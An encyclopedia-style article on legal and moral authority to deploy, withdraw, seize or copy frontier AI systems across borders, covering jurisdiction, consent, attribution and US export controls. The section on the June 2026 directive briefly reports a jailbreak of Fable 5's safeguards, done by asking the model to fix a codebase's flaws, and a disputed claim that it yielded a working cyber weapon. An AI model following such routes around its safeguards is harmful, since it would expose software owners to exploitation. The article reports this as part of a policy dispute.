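# Legitimate authority to deploy or seize frontier AI systems across borders

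## What it means to deploy or seize an AI system across borders

Legitimate authority to deploy or seize frontier AI systems across borders is a problem in international law and political philosophy. It concerns who may rightfully operate, withdraw, take over or disable an advanced AI system when its developer, computers, users or copies are in more than one state. A *frontier AI system* is a general-purpose AI model near the limit of current capability, together with the computers and software that run it. Little law addresses such systems directly, so lawyers rely on older rules, some settled and some disputed, and on analogies to cases about ships, embassies, rebel armies and abducted fugitives.

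### The parts of an AI system

The *model weights* are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Producing them is the expensive step. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited reported costs of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who holds a copy of the weights needs only the model's architecture, which is the structure into which the numbers fit, and computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). A thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

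Weights do nothing until a computer loads them. The computing hardware is in a data centre, and most customers reach the model through an access service, typically an application programming interface (API), which carries their requests to the data centre and returns the answers. In an October 2023 post quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said that outsiders got access through an API, while the weights of its most capable models stayed with OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. An AI system also includes the staff who hold the passwords and know how to keep it running, and the legal person, usually a company, that owns the rights in it.

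Suppose an American company owns a model and runs it on servers in Norway. The engineers with administrator passwords work in London. A ministry in Kenya uses the model through the API to process tax returns. Four governments have some power over this system. The United States can give the company orders, Norwegian police can enter the data center, and a British court can summon the engineers. Kenya can forbid its ministry to use the service or block the traffic, but it cannot reach the machines, the weights or the engineers. The *territorial state* is the state where the computers, people or copies in question are located, which is Norway for the servers and Britain for the engineers. The United States is the developer's *home state*.

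### Five acts

"Deploying" and "seizing" cover at least five acts, and the law treats them differently.

A company or government can *operate* a system in another state or against it. The American company operates its model in Kenya when it serves the ministry. An intelligence agency that used the same model to look for weaknesses in Kenyan networks would be operating it against Kenya.

*Withdrawing* a service means cutting off existing users. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent the developer Anthropic a letter about its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the government cited national security and told the company to suspend access by any foreign national. The German broadcaster DW reported that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.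 To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut the models off for all customers, including Americans.

*Taking control* may be physical, as when soldiers occupy the Norwegian data centre, or remote, as when an intruder with administrator passwords locks the owner out. *Copying the weights* means making a second file and taking it away. *Disabling* a system can mean cutting its power, corrupting its weights or bombing the building.

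Copying differs from the other acts because it leaves the owner in possession. Only one party can hold a data centre at a time, but many can hold copies of the same file. An advanced intruder can take the weights without altering the original, as SecurityWeek noted, so the owner may go on serving customers without knowing that a rival runs the same model. Returning the file would not undo the theft, since further copies may exist. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

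Occupying the Norwegian building has nearly the opposite effect. The American company loses its machines at once, but if it has another copy of the weights, it can start again wherever it finds enough computers. A state therefore needs only one copy to obtain a system, but has to reach every copy that someone could run to stop it.

### Legality, legitimacy and authority

*Legality* means complying with the applicable law, domestic or international. An act may satisfy one body of law and break the other. For example, a search warrant can be valid in an American court and still give no right to search a building in Norway.

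An act or institution is *legitimate* if there are good enough moral or political reasons for it, whatever its legal standing. In the best-known example of an act judged legitimate but illegal, the Independent International Commission on Kosovo reached that verdict in 2000 on NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. The bombing was illegal because the UN Security Council had not approved it, but the commission thought it was justified because diplomatic options had run out and the bombing freed most of Kosovo's people from oppression.

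*Legitimate authority* is a justified right to make a decision and have it respected, as distinct from the power to enforce it. A gang that holds the data centre has power over the model but no authority, because nobody is obliged to respect its orders. An engineer who shuts down a dangerous model without permission may have done the right thing, but a good result does not give her the authority to make that decision.

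### Making law for conduct abroad and enforcing it there

International law starts from territorial sovereignty, each state's supreme authority within its borders. Lawyers distinguish *prescriptive jurisdiction*, the power to make law for people, property or conduct, from *enforcement jurisdiction*, the power to carry out that law by acts such as arrest, search or seizure.

A state's power to make law extends well beyond its borders. *Extraterritoriality's Empire* (Criddle, 2024) sets out the accepted grounds, taken from an influential restatement of American foreign relations law. A state may regulate conduct on its territory and conduct abroad that has substantial effects there. It may also regulate its own nationals anywhere, foreign conduct that harms them, and foreign conduct aimed at its security or other fundamental interests. For a few crimes of universal concern, such as genocide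 and piracy, it needs no connection to the conduct. On these grounds, the United States could regulate what its company does in Norway, and Kenya could outlaw foreign uses of the model that do substantial damage in Kenya.

A state normally may not enforce its laws in another state's territory. The classic statement of this rule is in *The Case of the SS "Lotus"* (1927), which arose when a French steamer collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas and Turkey prosecuted a French officer. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, held that unless a rule permitted it, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another state". The court added that this does not by itself bar a state from trying a case at home about acts abroad.

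The distinction came up again in January 2026, after American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and brought him to the United States. The American ambassador told the Security Council that this was a law enforcement operation in support of lawful indictments. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Maduro’s Capture Was Not a Legal “Law Enforcement Operation”* (2026) argued that the indictment might well be valid and that an American court could try Maduro however he had arrived, but that enforcing law on another state's soil requires that state's consent. The same reasoning applies to a data centre, so an American warrant for a model's weights would not entitle American agents to collect them in Norway without Norway's consent.

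Criddle also wants tighter limits on lawmaking. He argues that the right of peoples to self-determination forbids a state from imposing its law on foreigners abroad who have not freely endorsed it, and he cites European Union rules on how Silicon Valley companies deploy AI as an example. He allows laws that follow treaties or custom, and laws governing a state's own expatriates if those expatriates keep full political rights. Other scholars defend extraterritorial laws as a way to supply global public goods. Criddle presents his thesis as a challenge to the conventional view, so it is contested, unlike the settled ban on enforcement abroad.

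A government can pressure a company at home and let the company act on its machines abroad. This method falls between the two powers and requires no agent to cross a border. The letter to Anthropic worked this way.

### How often operator and location fall under different states

The reach of that method depends on who runs the world's data centres. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute*, estimated this from public sources. They asked an AI search tool the same question about each of 193 countries, searched by hand where it returned nothing clear, and manually reviewed every entry. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, with data up to the third quarter of 2024. They counted a company as the operator if it ran the facility or provided cloud services from it. Because chip counts were public for few projects,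 they used investment value, $360 billion in all, as a proxy for computing capacity.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US firms | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese firms, in China and elsewhere | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic firms in other countries | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign firms | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
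| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American firms run fewer than one in five projects, but those projects account for almost half of the investment. The paper's headline figure for foreign operation, 53% of value, seems to include Chinese firms operating inside China. Without them, the share is about 49%. The largest uncertainty is that 36% of value has no known operator, partly because planned projects often have not announced one. Among projects with a known operator, American firms account for about three quarters of the value. The Chinese share is probably too low because data on China are limited.

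Richardson and colleagues also estimated that the US government could claim jurisdiction over roughly 76% of the world's computing capacity. They started from an industry estimate that 54% of capacity is on American soil and added 48% of the remaining 46%. The result is rough because the 48% is a share of money rather than capacity, and some of that money is for buildings that do not yet exist. A claim to jurisdiction is also weaker than control. The host state, the operator's home state and the users' states may all claim the same data centre, and the outcome depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements. Still, the figures are good evidence that the operator of a data centre on a country's own soil often answers to another state.

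### Three prohibitions

Three rules, listed here from least to most serious, limit what one state may do to another. The first forbids a *breach of sovereignty*, such as exercising state power on foreign territory without consent, even without violence. The second, the rule of *non-intervention*, forbids coercing another state in matters that are its own to decide, such as its political system or foreign policy. The third, Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, forbids a state to use force, or threaten to use it, against another state's territorial integrity or political independence.

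The International Court of Justice applied the rules on sovereignty, intervention and the use of force in 1986, when Nicaragua sued the United States over its support for the contras, a rebel army. Unauthorised American flights over Nicaragua breached its sovereignty. Arming and training the contras amounted to force, while giving them money was unlawful intervention but not in itself force. The court declined to treat an American trade embargo and cuts in aid as unlawful intervention.

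In the four-state example, foreign agents who secretly enter the Norwegian data centre and take a drive breach Norway's sovereignty. A missile strike on the centre is a use of force. Withdrawing the service from the Kenyan ministry would ordinarily break none of the three rules, and the ruling on the embargo supports that reading. The answer might change if a government threatened to stop Kenya's tax system unless Kenya changed its foreign policy, but this reasoning is by analogy. Copying the weights over a network is harder to classify because states disagree on whether sovereignty is a binding rule online.

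### When an act counts as a state's

These prohibitions bind states, so a private thief who copies the weights commits a crime under national law but does not breach Article 2(4). Whether an act breaches the prohibitions therefore depends heavily on *attribution*, the rules for deciding whose conduct counts as a state's. The International Law Commission (2007), a UN body of legal experts, set out these rules in articles it adopted in 2001. The Commission noted that the articles do not address the responsibility of companies and other non-state bodies.

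A state is responsible for the actions of its organs at every level, from the cabinet to a local police force, even if they exceed their orders. It would still be responsible if one of its military cyber units copied weights against instructions.

A company's acts are ordinarily its own, even if a state owns the company. When a state-owned Iranian oil company seized property, the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran, because there was no proof that the government had used its ownership to direct the seizure. A company's act counts as the state's if the company is using public powers given to it by law, as private prison guards do, or if it is in fact acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. A government's order to cut off foreign users is clearly the government's own act. It is less clear whether the developer's compliance is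 also the government's act, because the rule on instructions developed mostly from cases in which states had recruited auxiliaries and volunteers.

Judges have disagreed about how much control a state must have over a group before the group's acts are attributed to it. In the Nicaragua case, the court required effective control of the particular operation, and it refused to attribute everything the contras did to the United States, even though the United States had funded them heavily. An appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal later accepted "overall control" of an armed group as enough. The commission pointed out that the tribunal was deciding a different question, which was what rules of war applied.

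A state is not responsible for the conduct of an armed faction whose rebellion fails. If the faction becomes the government, however, the state is also responsible for what it did during the struggle, whether or not it came to power legitimately. For example, if a faction emptied a data centre in the first week of a civil war and later formed the government, the state could be responsible for that act.

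A state can also adopt a private act afterwards. In 1960 a group of Israelis seized the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Buenos Aires and took him to Israel, whose foreign minister called them a "volunteer group". The commission suggested that where a state's role at the time is in doubt, its later adoption of the conduct may settle the matter. Approval alone is not enough, because the state must make the conduct its own. Praising patriotic hackers would therefore not qualify, but taking and using the weights they stole comes closer. This, too, is an argument by analogy.

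### Five answers

An act that would otherwise breach these prohibitions can be lawful if someone entitled to speak for the state consents to it. The UN Charter also permits force in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it. Writers give these grounds different weight, and some look beyond them. One view is that outsiders may operate or seize a system only with the consent of the government in whose territory it is located. A second is that the developer's home state keeps authority over the system wherever it runs. A third is that a state under grave threat from an AI system may protect itself without anyone's permission. A fourth, held by those who distrust such unilateral judgments, is that only an international body can authorise force or seizure. A fifth is that authority depends on a just purpose and accountable rule, so a government may lack it and a body other than a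 state may have it.

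## The view that the territorial government's consent decides

On this view, the American military could run a model in the Norwegian data centre if Norway allowed it, and would have to stop if Norway withdrew its consent.

### Why consent might settle the matter

People who live near a data centre bear many of the consequences of what happens there. They may lose services if it fails, and they are in danger if an enemy bombs it. Their own government is the one they can petition and, in a democracy, vote out. Letting a foreign state decide would take the decision away from them.

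Consent is also easier to check than most moral claims. People will argue for years about whether a foreign operation made the world safer, but they can often establish whether a government asked for it and on what terms. Under the Institute of International Law's *Military assistance on request* (2011), the parties must notify the UN Secretary-General of any request that leads to military assistance. The Institute is an association of scholars and judges whose resolutions do not bind states, but lawyers often cite them as careful statements of the law.

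A third reason is that powerful states can always find grounds for interfering. The US Congress had accused Nicaragua's government of moving towards a communist dictatorship, violating human rights and building too large an army. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that none of this could justify the American actions. States may choose their own political systems, human rights treaties have their own monitoring arrangements, and no rule limits a state's armaments unless that state has accepted it. By analogy, a foreign government could not take over a Norwegian AI system merely because it thought the system too powerful.

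The argument from self-government is weaker when a government is not accountable to its people. Defenders of consent reply that if foreigners could decide which governments deserve to be asked for consent, powerful states could again choose when to act without it, which the rule is meant to prevent.

### The rule on invitation

*Intervention by invitation* is military action on another state's territory at the request of its government. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice described it as "already allowable at the request of the government of a State". The court held that an opposition group could not issue such an invitation, because otherwise any state could intervene at any time, on either side, and little would remain of the rule against intervention. By the same reasoning, an opposition party in Kenya could not authorise a foreign agency to take over the tax ministry's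 AI system.

Under the general rule in Article 20 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state's act does not wrong another state that validly consents to it, provided the act stays within the limits of the consent.

Lawyers explain this effect in two ways. In *Intervention by Invitation*, Corten sets out the argument that an invited operation never breaches the ban on force, because the UN Charter prohibits force by one state against another and an invited army is cooperating with the state it enters. The International Law Commission, which drafted the articles, instead listed consent with self-defence and necessity as a circumstance that makes otherwise wrongful conduct lawful or excusable. The difference matters when the facts are unclear, because under the commission's scheme a state that relies on such a circumstance has to prove it. An army running a model on foreign servers would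 therefore be wise to keep a record of the invitation.

### Three arrangements that depend on consent

Suppose Norway lets the American military run a planning model on servers in a Norwegian data centre. The United States needs Norway's agreement because its officers would be exercising American state power on Norwegian territory.

A *hunt forward* operation also starts with an invitation. US Cyber Command sends a team to a partner country to search for malicious software on networks the partner chooses. One team worked in Ukraine in the weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Such a team could bring an AI model to scan network traffic for intrusions.

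A *data embassy* is a set of servers that a state keeps abroad under an agreement that gives them protections similar to those of an embassy. Estonia made such an agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 so that copies of its most important registers would survive an attack that destroyed the originals. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the server rooms without Estonia's permission. The site remains part of Luxembourg, though people sometimes describe it as Estonian soil, and Luxembourg has agreed not to use its enforcement powers there. A state could store model weights in the same way.

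### The conditions of valid consent

Consent has to come from someone with authority to give it, and who that is depends on the act. An ambassador can let the host country's police into the embassy but normally could not grant a foreign army a base in the ambassador's own country. When Belgian troops entered the newly independent Congo in 1960, one issue was whether a regional authority could invite them or only the central government could. If the official who consented lacked that authority, it matters whether the foreign state knew or should have known.

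The company that owns the Norwegian data centre can rent servers to the American military, but it cannot waive Norway's sovereignty. A defence ministry that invites a hunt forward team may be able to give the team access to its own networks but not to those of the country's hospitals. Luxembourg's police need permission from Estonia's representative to enter the data embassy. In these examples it is clear who the government is, but in Venezuela that was in dispute.

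The government must also consent before the act or while it is under way. A state that approves afterwards may lose its right to complain, but that does not mean it had agreed at the time. If Norway found an unauthorised American model on the servers and let the matter drop, it might lose its claim without having made the earlier use lawful. The Institute of International Law also wants a separate request for each case of military assistance, even where a treaty already provides for it. On that approach, a general promise of cyber cooperation in an old defence treaty would not authorise sending in a military team with an AI model. A data embassy is not military assistance, so a standing agreement can cover it.

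Consent must be clear, so a foreign agency cannot rely on a guess that the government would have agreed if asked. It may, however, be able to rely on what officials did. In 1910 the Indian nationalist Vinayak Savarkar escaped from a British ship at Marseille, and a French gendarme helped the British recapture him. An arbitral tribunal found that the gendarme's conduct implied France's consent to the arrest.

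Clear consent is harder to get with AI, because the officials who agree may not understand what the model can do. Fraud or error can invalidate consent. If the Americans told Norway that their model planned supply flights, but it also selected targets, Norway could fairly object that it had never agreed to targeting. Software updates create a less obvious problem, since the Americans may have described the model honestly in January and installed a version with new abilities in June. No settled rule covers that case, but a careful agreement would list the permitted tasks and require new consent for any others.

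A government must also give its consent freely. The Nuremberg tribunal found that Austria had not consented to its annexation by Germany in 1938, and added that coerced consent would not have excused the annexation.

Finally, the foreign state has to stay *within the scope* of what the government allowed. Permission for commercial aircraft to cross a country does not cover aircraft carrying troops, and permission to run a model on local servers does not cover copying files from the neighbouring machines. Breaking a side condition is less serious. A visiting army that fails to pay its rent has acted wrongfully, but that does not make it an occupying army. A hunt forward team that delivered its report late would be in a similar position.

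One state's consent cannot waive another's rights. If the American military used the model in Norway to direct an unlawful attack on a third country, Norway's agreement would not be a defence against that country's claim, and Norway might be responsible too. West Germany faced a similar allegation after American military aircraft used its airfields during the 1958 intervention in Lebanon. It denied that the operation was an intervention, but it seems to have accepted that lending territory for an unlawful use of force would itself be wrongful. It is an open question whether lending computing power is equivalent to lending an airfield, but the possibility gives a host government its own reason to ask what a military model is for.

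### Scope and withdrawal in the Congo

The leading judgment on the scope and withdrawal of consent is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005). After Laurent-Désiré Kabila became president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo in May 1997, his government allowed Ugandan troops into the east to fight rebels who were attacking Uganda across the border. In April 1998 the two governments signed a protocol for their armies to cooperate on border security.

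Relations then broke down. On 28 July 1998 Kabila published a statement ending the Rwandan military presence. He wrote in its last sentence that this marked the end of the presence of all foreign forces, but he did not mention Uganda. Uganda argued that the statement applied only to Rwandans, and that in any case the Congo would have had to formally denounce the April protocol.

The court agreed that the statement was ambiguous but rejected the argument about formalities. The Congo had consented before the protocol existed, so it could withdraw its consent at any time without a special procedure. It had done so by 8 August at the latest, the closing day of a regional summit where it accused Uganda of invading. The consent had also been limited from the start to action against rebels near the eastern border, so even if it had lasted longer, it would not have covered Uganda's operations in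 August and early September against towns such as Beni and Kisangani.

Uganda also argued that the Congo had consented to Ugandan troops staying temporarily, because the ceasefire agreement the warring parties signed at Lusaka in July 1999 set a timetable for foreign forces to leave. The court disagreed, finding that the Congo had accepted an orderly way to end an existing situation without accepting that the situation was lawful. A later agreement, made at Luanda, differed in expressly authorising Ugandan troops to remain for a time in the Ruwenzori mountains.

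The judgment leaves some room for consent by conduct. The court inferred that the Congo had consented to Ugandan troops staying in early 1998 partly because it had not objected to them. A state that knows a foreign model is running on its networks and lets it continue may have consented in the same way. Consent is harder to infer for functions the state does not know about.

### A monitoring system that exceeds its terms

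Suppose Kenya invites an American cyber team to install an AI model on the networks of its treasury and tax ministry. The written terms allow the model, for six months, to read traffic, report intrusions and isolate infected machines. In the third month, the model traces an intrusion to a server in Tanzania. The American operators use the model, from the Kenyan network, to break into that server and erase it.

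The monitoring was lawful, but the attack went beyond what Kenya had consented to. The Americans are unlikely to succeed in arguing that they were still defending Kenya, because Kenya limited its consent by place and task as well as by general aim, just as the Congo limited its permission to fight rebels to the border area. Kenya also could not have waived Tanzania's rights. Kenya is probably not responsible for assisting the attack, since its officials did not know of it or mean to help.

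After hearing what has happened, Kenya's president announces on television that foreign operations on government networks are over. The Americans ask whether he means their team and point out that three months remain. They cannot insist on staying for those months, because in the Institute of International Law's view a government may end military assistance at any time, even if it agreed to it by treaty. Under the reasoning in the Congo case, they also cannot demand a special form of notice. If the speech was unclear, the foreign ministry could clarify it with a direct message.

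The model, however, is still running on several hundred machines. Removing it all at once might lock staff out of the tax system or expose the system to the original intruders. The law sets no deadline for a shutdown. A reasonable reading is that the Americans must end offensive use immediately and remove the model as quickly as they safely can, on Kenya's instructions. By analogy with the Lusaka agreement, if Kenya accepted a thirty-day removal plan, it would not be approving the attack, or even necessarily the model's presence during those thirty days. If both sides want the removal period to be lawful, Kenya should expressly authorise it, as the Congo did for the troops in the Ruwenzori.

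If the Americans left the model in place, they would be breaking international law, but lawyers would disagree about which rule. The International Law Association's *Use of Force* (2022), an interim report, lists troops who overstay after a state withdraws consent among possible breaches of the ban on force, even if nobody fires a shot. It would be a stretch to call the continued presence of software a use of force, since software is not an army. A breach of sovereignty is more plausible, at least for states that accept sovereignty as a binding rule online.

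Kenya can see troops leave, but it may not be able to tell whether a copy of the model remains on a forgotten machine or whether the team has kept the traffic it recorded. Kenya would be better protected if the original agreement gave it a list of every installation, access to the logs and its own way to switch off the model.

### Inviting foreign force into a civil war

The most disputed invitations come from governments fighting civil wars. Corten describes two schools of thought. Members of the first say a government's request is enough, whatever the foreign troops are there to do. They cite the many times states have helped each other's governments in internal conflicts, and they note that in the Nicaragua case the International Court of Justice did not limit the purposes for which a government may invite help.

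The second school believes that a people's right to self-determination limits what its government can request. Its members point out that the court called such interventions "allowable" rather than "allowed", which leaves room for conditions. The court did not need to state them because the case was about help for rebels. The school's members also cite a 1970 declaration in which the UN General Assembly told states not to interfere in civil strife in another state.

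The underlying disagreement is about what a state is. A government's invitation to foreign troops is the state's own choice if the government alone represents the state. But if the state also includes its population, and the population is fighting over who should govern, the troops may settle a question that belongs to the people.

The Institute has leaned towards the second school. In 1975 it resolved that outsiders should not send troops, technicians or weapons to any party to a civil war, including the government, though it allowed some help to a government as a *counter-intervention*. The International Law Association's committee noted that this resolution was controversial. The narrower 2011 resolution covers riots, isolated violence and terrorism below the level of a civil war, and prohibits assistance meant to support an established government against its own population.

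Corten sides with the second school, although he accepts that military help for a government is presumably lawful and help for rebels presumably unlawful. His evidence is what states said about operations in Mali, Iraq, Syria, Yemen and The Gambia between 2013 and 2017. He argues that intervening states never openly claim to be helping a government put down internal disorder. Their reluctance to say this is some evidence that they think such help would be unlawful. But governments also choose their words for political reasons, as he acknowledges, and foreign armies do help governments survive in practice, so the dispute remains open.

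Suppose a government in a civil war asks a foreign army for a model that finds rebel positions in drone footage. For the first school, the request is enough. Under the 1975 resolution, the model would probably count as war material and the accompanying engineers as technicians. The 2011 resolution would not apply, because this is a civil war. Even in a smaller conflict, it would not cover a model delivered over the internet, because it defines military assistance as sending armed forces. Corten prefers to judge an intervention by its object and effects, since motives are hard to prove. Under that test, it would matter whether the model interfered with the population's choice of government, regardless of what the foreign army intended.

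### What a government cannot consent to

A government can waive the state's rights but not the rights of the people who live there. The International Law Association's committee therefore treated consent as mainly settling whether foreign forces may be present. Consent cannot set aside humanitarian law, which governs how parties fight, or human rights law where it applies. It also cannot excuse a breach of a *peremptory norm*, a rule from which states may not depart, such as the ban on genocide.

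The court treated Uganda's conduct in the Congo the same way. According to its press release, *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), it found that Uganda had violated human rights and humanitarian law as well as the rules on force and intervention. A valid invitation would not have excused the human rights and humanitarian law violations, because they were separate breaches.

If a government invites a foreign military to run a surveillance model on its telephone network, the foreign military does not violate that government's sovereignty. But the people whose calls the model analyses keep their right to privacy against their own government. They may also have a claim against the foreign one, although states dispute how far human rights treaties bind them abroad. An invited army also may not use a model to direct attacks at civilians, even if the host government consents.

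The foreign state can also be responsible for what the host does with its help, but only if it knows the facts that make the host's act unlawful, intends to facilitate that act, and is bound by the same obligation. A state that supplies a general-purpose model without knowing that the police will use it to choose people for torture does not meet this test, but a state whose engineers knowingly adapt the model for that purpose probably does.

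### Consent and dependence on a foreign supplier

A critic may accept all these conditions and still object that consent means little when a government cannot manage without a foreign supplier. Many governments are in roughly that position, because American firms run so many of the large data centres outside the United States. Foreign customers had no say when Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

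Consent is legally invalid when another state has coerced it, but hard bargaining is not necessarily coercion. This distinction arose in a dispute after the First World War, when the United States sought compensation for an American company's oil facilities, which Romania had destroyed before German troops arrived. The United States claimed that Britain had compelled Romania to destroy them, and Britain answered that it had offered only persuasion and good counsel. Both governments accepted that a state is responsible for what it forces another to do, but they disagreed about whether Britain had forced Romania. For this form of responsibility, the International Law Commission later required pressure that leaves the weaker state no effective choice, and it thought that serious economic pressure could qualify.

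The Nicaragua case suggests that ordinary economic pressure rarely amounts to unlawful coercion. The International Court of Justice declined to treat the American embargo, aid cuts and 90 per cent cut in Nicaragua's sugar quota as unlawful intervention. A state need not keep trading with another unless a treaty or other legal duty requires it. The court did find that some of the measures were at odds with the purpose of a 1956 friendship treaty between the two countries, so a prior commitment can change the result.

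If the United States told Kenya to admit its monitoring team or lose the tax service, Kenya's agreement would probably be valid on this reasoning. Kenya could reply that it has the right to decide whom it admits to its networks, and that losing the system that collects its taxes is worse than losing sugar exports. No court has decided such a case. Kenya's consent would much more clearly be invalid if the United States threatened to bomb the ministry or corrupt its tax records through a hidden back door, because those threats would be unlawful.

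Consent can be legally valid and still carry little moral weight. If Kenya agreed only because it could not pay its civil servants without the tax system, the United States could not convincingly present the agreement as the free choice of the Kenyan people. Such dependence is a good reason to doubt the legitimacy of some agreements, but not to stop asking for consent, because a dependent country would then lose even its chance to refuse or set conditions.

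Dependence does the most harm to the right to withdraw. A country can usually send a hunt forward team home without much disruption, but it may need months to replace a model that processes its tax returns. A government can reduce the problem before it signs by paying for a second supplier, or by obtaining a copy of the weights and training its own staff to run the model. Some developers will refuse to hand over their weights, but the government can at least bargain for a notice period long enough to move to another system.

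## The view that the developer's home state has authority over its systems abroad

On the home-state view, the US government has the right to order an American company to stop serving Kenya immediately, wherever the servers and users are. A notice period in the company's contract would not bind the government, and the company would probably obey the order and deal with the contract later.

### Why the home state might decide

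Part of the case rests on the home state's responsibility. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, a study for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Fried traces Washington's position to its policy of stopping dangerous technology from spreading. When US officials judge that a model is highly capable and open to misuse, they regard limiting its spread as part of a sovereign's responsibility. They can also make the company repair the model, which Norway and Kenya cannot do. If a criminal used an American model to rob a Kenyan bank, the United States would not automatically be liable, but Kenya would still ask Washington why it had allowed the release.

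A state may regulate its own companies wherever they operate, and this is the most settled part of the case. The United States could order the American company to switch off its model in Norway and fine the company at home if it refused.

A state also generally has no duty to supply foreigners. Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026), an essay criticising American controls on AI chips, accepts that states have a recognised right to control what leaves their territory and that international law limits this right only modestly. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules restrict some export limits on goods but make a broad exception for national security. A WTO panel has held that a state invoking this exception is not the sole judge of whether it applies, but the panel left the state a lot of discretion. No panel has applied these rules to AI chips, and it is even less clear that rules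 on goods would cover a model that customers use over the internet.

Defenders of this view can add that if the home state did not decide, the company would. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to an earlier model, Mythos Preview, because the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and foreign governments had no vote on that decision either. The argument is that if someone in America is going to make such decisions, it should be a government that voters can remove.

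### How a home state controls a model abroad

The main American instrument is the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. They cover goods, software and "technology", which is roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. BIS can list an item publicly, so that every exporter knows when to apply for a licence. It can also write privately to inform a company that certain transactions now require a licence. Commerce has sent these "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to exporters of semiconductors to China, according to Just Security, an American legal forum.

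Under the *deemed export* rule, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If an American developer gave controlled weights to a Kenyan engineer in San Francisco, the law would treat this much like sending the weights to Kenya. The rule does not apply to American citizens or lawful permanent residents who receive the technology.

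The United States also claims power over chips that foreign companies make abroad. Under the *foreign direct product rule*, it can forbid the sale of a chip from a Taiwanese factory if the factory used American design tools or equipment. According to Völkerrechtsblog, foreign firms comply because losing access to American customers, software and banks could ruin them. That explains why the rule works, but a state's right to govern its own companies does not justify a rule that binds foreign ones.

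Foreign developers can rent chips instead of importing them, so governments have turned to cloud operators. BIS had long held that using software remotely is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the international law firm Mayer Brown, cites three BIS advisory opinions to this effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that on 16 November Commerce issued an interim rule to address a loophole that had let Chinese AI developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres.

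A home state can also attach conditions to access. It may approve a list of customers, ask the developer to release a model in stages, or ask for time to test it before release. The United States did all three in 2026, and also issued a deemed export order that applied to the developer's own staff.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the general public, while Mythos 5 went to a limited group with some of Fable 5's safeguards lifted. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary.

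The government did not publish the letter, but journalists obtained it. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes it as requiring Anthropic, until further notice, to get an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Commerce had formally imposed a licence requirement rather than a ban, but Anthropic had no licence, so it had to stop serving foreigners at once.

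Anthropic cut off Americans too, although Commerce had not ordered it to, because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). This is the company's own account, but it is plausible. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client advisory from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, notes that requests also reach a model through other companies' software and autonomous agents. A sales tool in Ohio might pass on a question from a colleague in Norway without Anthropic learning who asked it.

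The two sides disagree about what prompted the order. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had found a *jailbreak*, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak.

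The government's account comes mostly from individuals. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the version given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon operable. In his account, the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. An unnamed senior official told Fox Business that the company's handling of the problem had destroyed trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic's statement of 12 June did not mention a request to withdraw the model.

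Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without the technical evidence, which the government has not published. Anthropic said that the American government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. That statement does not support the claim by some critics of the order that the government had cleared the model, because testers may take part without approving the result.

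### Whether using a model is an export

The letter relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on new technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation about military-intelligence users and uses in certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation fits the order badly, because Commerce used a rule about military intelligence in particular countries to restrict all foreigners, whatever their nationality or work.

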